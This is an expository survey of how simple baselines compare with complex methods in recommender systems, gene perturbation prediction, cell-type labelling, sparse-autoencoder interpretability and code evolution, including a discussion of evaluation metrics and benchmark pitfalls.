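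Copying then spreads poor baseline results from paper to paper. The DGCF paper took its settings for three baselines from an earlier paper that had never tuned the embedding size, written by the same team. Most of the baseline scores in the BIGCF paper are identical to those in a paper from the year before. But copying can also help, and Lin praises language researchers for copying the best published results table and adding a row, because this forces them to compare their work with the strongest rival. Rendle and colleagues go further and would discourage authors from running many baselines themselves, preferring a few standard benchmarks on which a whole community has tuned the old methods. Their proposal only works if someone does the tuning, which did not happen on MovieLens 10M.

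The choice of baselines matters as much as their tuning. Papers that propose neural methods tend to compare them with other neural methods. NeuMF became a standard baseline for later networks, although a linear regression beats it on one of the two datasets it was originally tested on and ItemKNN beats it on the other. Each new network can then beat the last one without anyone checking whether any of them beats the older methods. This is easier when papers use different datasets. The 108 papers in the 2009 survey used 83 different test collections. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues counted over 20 public datasets in the papers they examined, and most of the datasets appeared in only one or two papers.

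These problems stem from what conferences reward. Lin writes that a paper practically needs a "win" to get into a top search conference. Few researchers would get a publication out of a well-tuned old method, because it is not new. In 2009, Armstrong and colleagues set up a public database of search results so that reviewers could check new claims against old scores. They warned that authors who used it would risk rejection, because few new methods could compete with those scores.

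To reward researchers for rerunning earlier work, RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems, opened a track for such papers in 2020. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) reviews the track's first six years. It grew from two papers in 2020 to 22 in 2025, partly because it had begun to accept datasets, software and surveys. Said and Bellogín conclude that the track has made research more transparent, but that its papers mostly rely on the same few datasets and metrics as the rest of the field. For 2026 the organisers limited the track to reruns and shared resources, and now expect a rerun to produce a new finding.

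## Predicting how cells respond to gene changes

The task is to predict how the activity of thousands of genes changes when an experimenter turns one or two of them up or down. Researchers here argue mostly about how to score the predictions, whereas the main problem in search and recommendation was weak baselines. In a 2025 comparison in *Nature Methods*, none of seven deep-learning models beat very simple baselines. Other researchers replied that the usual metrics give a high score to any model that predicts the same average response every time, and that deep models beat the baselines on better metrics.

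### Why laboratories want the predictions

When a gene is active, the cell copies it into RNA. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts these copies in individual cells, which measures the activity, or expression, of thousands of genes at once. Researchers combine it with CRISPR, a tool that can turn a chosen gene down (CRISPR interference) or up (CRISPR activation). They make different changes, called perturbations, in different cells, sequence the cells, and average the measurements from cells that received the same perturbation. This gives one expression profile per perturbation, plus one for control cells.

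Nobody can run every such experiment. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs, and the response also depends on the type of cell. *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole, Huizing and colleagues, 2026) points out that accurate predictions would save laboratory work in the search for treatments and could warn of side effects that often appear only late in drug development. A model that predicts well may also have learned something about which genes control which.

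### Seven models on pairs of genes

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025), Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested five foundation models trained on large collections of single-cell data (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep models, GEARS and CPA. scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed to predict the effects of gene changes, so the researchers added a ridge regression to turn their internal representations into expression values.

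The first test used data from Norman and colleagues, who had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in the leukaemia cell line K562. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this with five random splits.

They compared the models with two rules that have no fitted weights. The "no change" rule predicts the control profile $y^{\varnothing}$. The "additive" rule adds up the two single effects:

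$$\hat{y}^{\text{additive}} = y^A + y^B - y^{\varnothing}$$

Here $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the profiles measured after turning up gene A alone and gene B alone. If a third gene has an expression of 2.0 in control cells, 3.0 after A and 2.5 after B, the additive prediction for the pair is 3.5. Because the values are logarithms, adding the changes multiplies the effects, so if A doubles a gene's activity and B triples it, the rule predicts roughly a sixfold increase.

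The error was the straight-line ($L_2$) distance between the predicted and measured profiles over the 1,000 most highly expressed genes. All seven models had substantially higher errors than the additive rule, although the rule used no data on pairs. The result was the same for a correlation measure and for other subsets of genes, including those that changed most.

The additive rule is hard to beat because genes rarely interact. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues looked for genes whose response to a pair of changes differed from the sum of their responses to each change by more than noise would explain. They found 5,035 cases among 124,000 combinations of gene and pair, or 4%. Deep models could still be useful if they found these interactions, which the additive rule can't do because it assumes there are none.

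No model found interactions between genes better than the "no change" rule. Where the single effects are large and positive, this rule's predictions are far below the additive sum, so it in effect predicts buffering, meaning a joint effect smaller than the sum. Buffering was about four times as common as synergy, where the joint effect exceeds the sum (2.3% of all values against 0.6%). The deep models also predicted mostly buffering, and their rare predictions of synergy were seldom right.

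### Genes that no one has perturbed

GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation are also meant to predict the effect of perturbing a gene that was never perturbed in the training data. The second test used three CRISPR interference datasets, two from Replogle and colleagues (K562 and RPE1 cells) and one from Adamson and colleagues (K562 cells). One baseline, the training mean, predicts the average profile over all the training perturbations, whichever gene is perturbed.

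The other baseline was a linear model. Let $Y$ be the table of training profiles, with one row per measured gene and one column per perturbation, and let $b$ be the training mean. The model is

$$\hat{Y} = G\,W P^\top + b$$

Each row of $G$ describes a measured gene by ten numbers, and each row of $P$ describes a perturbed gene by ten numbers. $W$ is a 10 × 10 table of weights that links the two. The steps are:

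1. Run a principal component analysis on $Y$ and use the ten main patterns as $G$. Genes that rise and fall together across the experiments get similar rows.
2. Copy the rows of $G$ that belong to the perturbed genes into $P$.
3. Find $W$ with a ridge formula, which here needs a penalty on both sides:

$$W = (G^\top G + \lambda I)^{-1} G^\top (Y - b)\, P\, (P^\top P + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

To predict the effect of perturbing a new gene, the model uses that gene's row in $G$ in place of $P$. This works because the other experiments measured the gene's activity, even though none of them targeted it. The model in effect assumes that genes with similar activity patterns have similar effects when turned down.

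No deep model consistently beat the training mean or the linear model. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then used the gene representations from scGPT and GEARS in the linear model, which did as well as or better than the original networks. The linear model also beat the training mean when it used representations from scGPT and scFoundation, so these contained some useful information, but it did not consistently beat the version that used ten numbers from the training data instead.

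Only the linear model with $P$ taken from the other Replogle cell line consistently beat every other approach. It had an unusual advantage, because $P$ came from data on what happened when the same gene was turned down in different cells. Its success is good evidence that perturbation data are more useful for pretraining than ordinary cell data, but this isn't a fair comparison between a linear model and a network.

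The researchers took more care than most to avoid handicapping the complex models. They asked the models' developers to check the code, and when CPA's developers sent a correction that made CPA worse, they kept the original version. They also gave UCE and scBERT the true measured value of the perturbed gene. But they mostly used default settings and stopped fine-tuning scFoundation after three days.

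They attribute the earlier, more favourable results to weak baselines, a problem also found in search and recommendation research. The linear baseline in the scGPT paper seems to have predicted no change for every unseen gene, and CPA, which these papers often use for comparison, was not designed for unseen genes.

Others found much the same. Viñas Torné and colleagues (2025) report in *Systema* that, across ten datasets, simple averages perform comparably to CPA, GEARS and scGPT. Csendes and colleagues (2025) add in *Benchmarking foundation cell models for post-perturbation RNA-seq prediction* that the standard datasets contain many cells but few distinct perturbations, from 87 in Adamson to 1,544 in Replogle's RPE1 data. A network therefore has only a few hundred examples, or perhaps a thousand, from which to learn what each gene does.

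### Why predicting the average scores well

Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, asked why the training mean does so well and found two reasons.

The first is control bias. Perturbed cells differ from control cells in ways unrelated to the particular gene, for example because the procedure stresses them. A popular metric, Pearson delta, is the correlation between the predicted and measured changes from control, so predicting these shared differences raises the score. Suppose every perturbation shifts the expression of four genes by 2, 1, −1 and −2, and the perturbation of interest also raises the second gene by 1. The measured change is (2, 2, −1, −2). A model that always predicts the average response, (2, 1, −1, −2), has a correlation of 0.97 with it, although the prediction contains nothing specific to this perturbation.

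The second reason is signal dilution. Most perturbations noticeably change only a small share of genes, but the mean squared error weights all genes equally. Suppose 20 of 5,000 genes change by 2 units each. A model that predicts no change for any gene has an error of 20 × 4 / 5,000 = 0.016. A model that captures all 20 changes but is off by 0.15 on every gene has a higher error, 0.0225.

Mejia and colleagues checked their explanation on 10,000 simulated datasets. The training mean's Pearson delta rose with the size of the control bias (a correlation of 0.54) and fell with the number of control cells (−0.48). Having fewer control cells makes the control average noisier, and that noise enters both the predicted and the measured changes, which makes them look more alike.

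### Calibrated metrics

Mejia and colleagues made two changes to the metrics. They measured changes from the average perturbed cell instead of from control cells, which removes the shared shift. They also gave each gene a weight $w_i$ according to how strongly it distinguishes this perturbation from the others:

$$\text{WMSE} = \sum_i w_i\,(\mu_i - \hat{\mu}_i)^2 \qquad\qquad R^2_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(\hat{d}_i - d_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i\,(d_i - m)^2}$$

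Here $\mu_i$ is gene $i$'s measured expression, $d_i$ is its difference from the average perturbed cell, $m$ is the weighted mean of these differences, and hats mark predictions. Always predicting the average makes every $\hat{d}_i$ zero, so the numerator becomes the weighted sum of squares of the $d_i$ around zero. This is never smaller than the denominator, which is the weighted sum of squares around $m$, so the training mean can't score above 0.

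They also added an upper reference point, the technical duplicate, which uses a random half of the cells that received a perturbation to predict the other half. No model can be expected to do much better than a repeat of the experiment.

A comparison with a baseline is only as good as its metric, and these two reference points make it possible to test the metric before testing any model. A useful metric should put the duplicate far above the training mean. If the two score about the same, a tie between a network and the mean says nothing about the network. Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, ran this kind of check on 13 metrics and 14 datasets. They found that mean squared error and Pearson delta were often poorly calibrated, while weighted and rank-based metrics were consistently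 good. (According to Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026), the version since published in *Nature Biotechnology* covers up to 18 metrics.)

On the well-calibrated metrics, deep models beat the training mean, the "no change" rule and linear baselines. For pairs of genes, they beat the additive rule (adding up the two measured effects) only "in some cases". So even by the defenders' account, the additive rule remains a serious competitor.

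### Objections to the new metrics

In their slides *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) replied that every metric has drawbacks. Scoring only the genes that changed most emphasizes affected genes, but it "lacks all negative examples", so a model is not penalized for predicting changes in genes that stayed the same. Weighting the genes reduces this problem but does not remove it. Mejia and colleagues square the weights, so a gene with a tenth of the top gene's test statistic gets about a hundredth of the top gene's weight, and a false prediction for that gene is barely penalized.

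Palla, in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, accepts that the new metrics are better but objects to the new reference point, the average perturbed cell. If that average includes the test perturbations, information about the test set leaks into the score. If it includes only the training perturbations, the score depends on the data split, so results from different splits are not comparable.

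The main options compare as follows:

| Metric | Score for always predicting the average | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, all genes | Good | Unchanged genes can hide the signal |
| Correlation of changes from control | Good | Shared shifts inflate it |
| Correlation of changes from the average perturbed cell | No better than chance | Depends on the dataset and split |
| Weighted squared error | Poor | Little penalty for false changes |
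| Ranking: is the prediction closest to the right perturbation? | Chance | Ignores much of the error in size |

A more technical flaw affects metrics based on statistical significance. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) points out that many models output a single profile per perturbation, which evaluation software copies to match the number of real cells. The software then runs a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the values and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Suppose the predicted value for a gene is higher than the values in 60 of 100 control cells. Testing that value once gives no evidence of a change (p = 0.73), but testing 100 copies gives a significant result (p = 0.009), even though the copies add no information.

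Of 621 million combinations of perturbation and gene, 67% were significant, including many with tiny predicted effects. Precision is the share of a model's top genes that are also among the real top genes. When the researchers lengthened the list of top genes from 50 to as many as 4,000, the best model by precision changed in 87% of the evaluations. For the other three metrics, it changed in at most a third.

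After allowing for this, Panagopoulos and colleagues compared eight methods, all with default settings, on six datasets. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, performed best overall. Its inputs came from Gene Ontology, a public catalogue of what each gene is known to do. It beat both a linear model and GEARS, a neural network that also uses Gene Ontology.

### Larger datasets and harder cases

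Complex models can also come out ahead without better metrics. Cole and colleagues, most of whom work at the company GenBio AI, tested over 600 models and used ordinary $L_2$ distance for their main results. On the Norman data, they saw the same pattern as the critics. But on a larger collection of four cell lines with about 2,000 perturbations each, some gene representations did much better than simple baselines. On K562 cells, the best one closed 77% of the gap between the training mean and the estimated experimental error.

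This gain came from the gene representations, not from a complex predictor. Cole and colleagues used nearest neighbours, which predicts a new gene's effect by averaging the measured effects of the genes with the closest representations. GEARS and three kinds of generative model did no better. The ten best representations all drew on prior knowledge, such as databases of gene interactions or written descriptions of genes. Those from models trained on single-cell data, including GenBio's own, did worse. This fits with the random forest's success. It conflicts with the 2025 comparison less than the two papers' titles suggest, because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues mostly tested single-cell models, which are still not the best option.

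*Diversity by Design* dealt with averages over whole test sets, but some perturbations are harder to predict than others. *Where Simple Baselines Fail*, presented at ICML 2026, measures how much of the range between the two controls a simple baseline already covers for each perturbation. Across nine datasets, baselines nearly solved about 40% of perturbations and did badly on about 30%. On that 30%, scGPT, GEARS and a model called PRESAGE did better than the baselines. These models predicted which genes respond and in which direction, but not by how much.

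That result needs some caution because selecting the cases where one method did worst makes other methods look better, even if all of them are equally good overall. A fairer test would also check how the baselines do on the cases where the deep models did worst.

Filtering the test data can also make baselines look better than they are. *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, by Sun, Zhu and Chen, tested a majority vote, which predicts each gene's most common response. Its accuracy was 0.62 to 0.80 on curated benchmarks but fell sharply on the full, unfiltered data.

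### The Virtual Cell Challenge

In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, ran a public contest on this task. More than 1,200 teams submitted results, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. Teams received data for 150 perturbed genes and had to predict the effects of perturbing others. BiopharmaTrend describes three metrics, each scaled against a baseline built from the cells' average response: absolute error, agreement on which genes changed, and a discrimination score based on whether each prediction is closest to the right perturbation.

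The contest shows how the choice of metrics affects the models people build. Predicting the average response is hard to beat on absolute error but does no better than chance on discrimination, so most of the available points were in discrimination. A participant who blogs as lcmchris writes that the discrimination score almost alone decided the contest. Another commentator, Chu, reports that the top entrants did not try to predict the size of the effects accurately, because doing so earned no points. Their models would be of little use to a drug developer who needs to know how strongly a gene responds.

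Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) covers the company's competition entry, a simple regression model first described in 1970 (presumably ridge regression, which dates from that year). It led the public leaderboard for a while and finished 15th out of more than 300 final entries. It was also among the best on the wider set of metrics the organisers used for a separate "generalist" prize, which Altos Labs won with a neural network trained on over 7 million cells.

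The 2026 contest is harder because teams get no training set and must predict the effect of turning genes down in six cell lines for which their models have had no perturbation data (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). Simple methods can also do well on new cell types, as *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) reports for four datasets where the stimulus is known and only the group of cells is new.

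### CellGemma

The strongest recent result for deep learning comes from CellGemma, a language model that Google DeepMind and its partners published on 1 December 2026. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) trained it on 564 million single-cell profiles and then on data from 15,905 perturbations, including drugs and gene changes. They tested it in 32 settings with held-out genes, drugs or cell types. They scored it by the correlation between predicted and measured expression changes, as a share of the highest score that noise in the data allows.

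CellGemma scored 49%, clearly better than the 33% from a trivial baseline that predicts the average response. The best earlier model with similarly broad coverage scored 31%, slightly below that baseline. But the baseline still scores two thirds as much as CellGemma, probably because the metric still counts the shift that all perturbations share. It would be useful to repeat the comparison with changes measured from the average perturbed cell.

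CellGemma builds on the baseline by learning to predict how each response deviates from the average, so it starts with what a trivial predictor gets right. Training a forecasting network on the errors of a linear model uses the same idea.

The researchers also tested CellGemma without relying on any of these metrics, by using it to search for drugs that would make thyroid cancer cells display more of the protein GPNMB, which engineered immune cells can target. In the laboratory, some of the suggested compounds increased GPNMB and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, although the effects varied between cell lines. A comparable search with a simple baseline would show how much of this success depended on the large model.

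### Labelling cell types

Researchers also use single-cell language models to label cells by type, such as T cells or tumour cells. Logistic regression is the natural baseline for this task, and Boiarsky, Singh and colleagues compared it with scBERT and scGPT in *A Deep Dive into Single-Cell RNA Sequencing Foundation Models* (2023).

A 2026 benchmark in *Scientific Reports*, summarised in *Simple models beat complex AI in cell typing* (Yesil, 2026), compared logistic regression with scGPT at identifying cell types in 1.3 million cells from six public collections. The logistic regression used the activity of the genes in scGPT's vocabulary. Its macro F1, which averages the F1 score over cell types so that rare types count as much as common ones, was between 0.94 and 0.99 on every collection. On breast cancer cells it scored 0.993, against 0.975 for scGPT after full fine-tuning.

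The benchmark also measured calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are right. Logistic regression's confidence was off by an average of 1.3 percentage points or less on each of the six collections. When the researchers fitted logistic regression to scGPT's representations of the cells, its confidence was much less reliable. This matters because a biologist may use the confidence to decide which cells to check by hand.

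The test and training cells came from the same collection, which is the easiest case. Annotators also usually assign the reference labels by grouping cells by gene activity, so a weighted sum of gene activity may recover the labels easily. Labelling is harder across many tissues. In *scTab*, Fischer, Fischer and colleagues trained models on 22.2 million cells and found that this task requires nonlinear models, and that their network kept improving with more data and more weights.

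Fine-tuning can matter more than the choice of model. *Benchmarking cell type annotation in spatial transcriptomics* (2026) compares methods on about 39,000 cells from a cancerous lymph node. A partly fine-tuned scGPT had the highest accuracy, 0.672, but scGPT with only its final layer retrained reached 0.467. scANVI, the best method that wasn't a foundation model, reached 0.655. scANVI is a neural network, so the result doesn't show how accurate logistic regression would have been on the same cells.

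## Research on language models: sparse autoencoders and program search

In 2025 and 2026, researchers compared two popular methods from language-model research with much simpler ones. Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal activity into features that people can read. Program search uses a language model to write code and improve it over many rounds. Simple methods did as well or better on most tests, although supporters of sparse autoencoders have since closed part of the gap. In many of these comparisons both methods run on the same large model, so it isn't obvious what makes the simple one cheap.

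### Training a sparse autoencoder

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents a token as a list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, an activation has 2,304 numbers. Each number usually responds to several unrelated things, so a researcher learns little by reading them one by one. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model stores more concepts than an activation has numbers. Each concept is a direction in the space of activations, and only a few are active at once.

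A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that tries to recover these directions. It turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of feature values $z$, then rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $f$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective as

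$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises heavy use of features. Suppose each activation has two numbers and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The second term is 7λ with two features and 5λ with one, so training favours the single feature. Real SAEs are much larger. Those that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B have 73,728 features, 32 for each number in the activation.

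Nobody specifies which concepts the network should find. Afterwards, another language model writes a short label for each feature, based on the texts that activate the feature most.

Researchers proposed using these features to detect concepts and to steer models. Detection means checking whether a concept's feature is active in a text. Steering means raising the feature's value while the model writes so that the concept appears in the output. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into every response.

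### The simple rivals

Three simple methods need a person to name the concept first. One is a linear probe, a logistic regression trained on labelled examples to predict from the activation whether the concept is present.

The difference in means uses the same examples but needs no training. One averages the activations $h$ of texts with the concept and of texts without it, and subtracts:

$$w = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

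Researchers can detect the concept by taking the dot product of $w$ and a new activation. They can steer the model by adding a multiple of $w$ to its activations as it generates text.

The third baseline is plain prompting, which means asking a language model whether the text contains the concept (for detection) or instructing it to include the concept (for steering).

A direction that detects a concept well can be poor for steering. Suppose a concept raises only the first number of an activation, while unrelated noise raises the first and second numbers equally. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise. Steering along the probe's direction would also lower the second number, which is unrelated to the concept. The difference in means would point along the first number only, as long as the noise averages out.

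### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. They took the concepts from the published labels of existing SAE features. A language model wrote examples for each concept, and the supervised methods were trained on 144 examples per concept. The detection test also included hard negatives, such as texts that use a related word in another sense.

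To test steering, they gave the model ordinary instructions and had a language model rate each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. They chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. The table shows averages over the four layers:

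| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which learns one direction for both jobs.

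The SAE's poor detection score comes mostly from the labels. When Wu and colleagues instead picked the feature that best separated the training examples, its AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That still isn't a strong result, because a logistic regression on word counts reached 0.914 without using the model's internals. The examples came from a language model told to include the concept, so they probably contain telltale words, and the test is too easy to separate the better methods.

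Prompting steers models far better than any other method tested. Only some of the simple baselines steer better than the SAEs, despite the paper's subtitle, which claims that "even simple baselines" outperform them. The linear probe steers worse than the SAE. The difference in means scores 45% higher than the SAE on average, but wins on only about 59% of concepts. On the smaller model, the SAEs were also at a disadvantage because their developers had trained them on the base version of Gemma, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

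### Probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, studied only detection, using 113 existing yes-or-no datasets instead of artificial text. The tasks included telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player and identifying front-page headlines. The SAE probes and the baselines both used Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token. For the SAE probes, the researchers kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression on them. The baselines were five ordinary classifiers fitted directly on the activations, including logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees.

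An SAE computes its features from the activation, so they can't contain more information than the activation does. They could still help if they arrange that information better, especially when examples are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore also tested small training sets (down to two examples), unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

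Their main measure imitates what a practitioner would do. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, first using only the baselines and then with SAE probes added. A method that is worse on average can still help if it is best on some datasets and validation scores identify which ones. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them didn't help with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. Validation scores are unreliable when labels are wrong or the test data is shifted, so for those cases they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better.

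One example shows why performance fell on shifted data. A feature that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French. The feature responded mainly to the English words, and its label did not indicate this.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes that use every token in a text instead of only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated this and saw the SAE probes' win rate rise from 2.2% to 19.6% of datasets. When they also gave the baseline every token, using a probe that learns how much weight to give each one, the rate fell to 8.7%. They say this test covered 60 datasets, but the percentages fit one, nine and four wins out of 46, so the changes rest on few datasets.

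Other researchers have reported better results for SAE probes. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cautions against attributing the disagreement only to how the studies handle tokens, because they also differ in their features, classifiers and baselines.

### Choosing better features for steering

The main reply to AxBench's steering results is that it used the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that respond to certain input words from features that make the model produce certain words. Few features do both. Increasing a feature that responds to "primary" made the model write "school" over and over, as if "primary" had just appeared in the input. Increasing a feature that promotes "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

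To find the second kind, they compute an output score. They raise a feature strongly while the model continues a neutral phrase such as "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the words linked to that feature become. This takes one run of the model per feature and no labelled examples. They then steered only with features above a threshold:

| Steering score, Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
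|---|---|---|
| SAE, as published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, re-run without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as published | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as published | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompt, as published | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the published scores, but their re-run without any filter already scored well above those. The filter itself raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The rest of the improvement came from other differences, such as a different language model as judge, and the rival methods weren't re-run with that judge.

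The filter also drops concepts for which the SAE has no suitable feature, while the averages for the competing methods cover all the concepts. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept can't drop it. In an experiment across all layers, a threshold of only 0.01 removed about 60% of the features.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They ran the model on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and labelled each feature with the user-assigned tag that best fitted the posts where it was active. With these labels, SAE steering came close to LoRA's published score but still trailed prompting. The comparison with LoRA is generous to SAE steering, because they did not re-run LoRA, which might also have scored higher with the new labels. Prompting did, possibly because a tag like "baseball" is easier to work into a text.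 Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, and think it is mainly useful for checking whether a feature's label is right.

Choosing which SAE features to steer with remains an unsolved problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer towards it. One concept is often split over several features, and those that point in nearly the same direction as a linear probe tend to steer about equally well. The linear probe, a simple baseline, is therefore a useful guide for choosing SAE features.

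### Finding concepts nobody named

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that those results all concern known concepts. A probe, a difference in means and a prompt all require someone to name the concept. An SAE lists thousands of concepts without anyone specifying them first, so a researcher can look for the ones that predict clicks on a headline, or the ones a model uses when it adds two numbers.

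The distinction is sensible and explains why the SAE did badly in AxBench, where the concept is always given. But discovery needs baselines too. A researcher could ask a language model to read popular and unpopular headlines and suggest what separates them, or check which words differ most in frequency between the two groups.

Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that seemed to conflict with the labels in CoLA, a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of the sentences it flagged were ungrammatical but labelled "grammatical". When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, their verdicts differed from 25% of the labels. Logistic regression on the activations also flagged such sentences, but the researchers had noticed the problem through the SAE, and the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences.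 In another dataset, the researchers used a feature to find that AI-written texts ended with a full stop more often than human ones, which a baseline probe could also have shown.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used a different kind of baseline, an SAE with some of its parts kept at or near their random starting values. If such an SAE scores as well as a fully trained one, the score can't be evidence that training found the model's real concepts. The strictest versions freeze either the encoder or the decoder directions. A looser version lets the decoder directions move, but only if their cosine similarity to their starting values stays at least 0.8.

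The looser version nearly matched the trained SAE, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a language model could describe the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the "random" features could still learn a lot during training. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

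The strict versions did worse on most measures. With a frozen decoder, the fact-editing score was about 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE. But the frozen decoder tied with the trained SAE on single-feature detection, where both scored 0.70 in one setting. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance, so the detection score alone is poor evidence of learning.

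Another test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of these directions while explaining about 71% of the variance, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. An SAE used to discover concepts may therefore miss rare ones, which could be the ones a researcher most wants to find.

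### Program search against repeated sampling

Computers can automatically score solutions to many problems, such as placing 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. In program search, also known as code evolution, a language model writes programs that propose solutions. The system scores them, gives the model some of the better ones to improve, and repeats. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used this approach to improve several mathematical bounds, and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve is an open-source system of the same kind.

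*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares code evolution systems with two simple methods. Repeated sampling gives the model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. Sampling in rounds asks for a batch of programs, then adds three that ran successfully to the prompt for the next batch, choosing them at random regardless of score.

| Task | Rival system | Limit for each method | Repeated sampling at least as good | Sampling in rounds at least as good |
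|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical bounds | ShinkaEvolve | $20 per problem | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions | AIDE | 24 hours per competition | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 10 optimisation problems | ShinkaEvolve | 50 programs per problem | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Gideoni and colleagues conclude that at least one baseline matched or beat the specialised system in every setting. That is correct, but it counts ties and relies on choosing the better of two baselines after seeing the results. On the nine mathematical bounds, sampling in rounds won four times, tied twice and lost three times, while plain repeated sampling lost five times. In the machine-learning competitions, repeated sampling was clearly worse than AIDE. ShinkaEvolve also ran only once per mathematical problem because the experiments were expensive.

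The comparison was fair to ShinkaEvolve. One of the three researchers works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, and the system's lead developer helped with the runs. The researchers also adjusted its settings because the defaults weren't competitive.

None of the $20 methods did well on every problem. One problem is to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one in eleven dimensions. Mathematicians knew an arrangement of 592, and AlphaEvolve found one of 593. Both baselines reached 438, and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve had more expert guidance and probably a much larger budget, so this result doesn't show whether the guidance or the budget made the difference.

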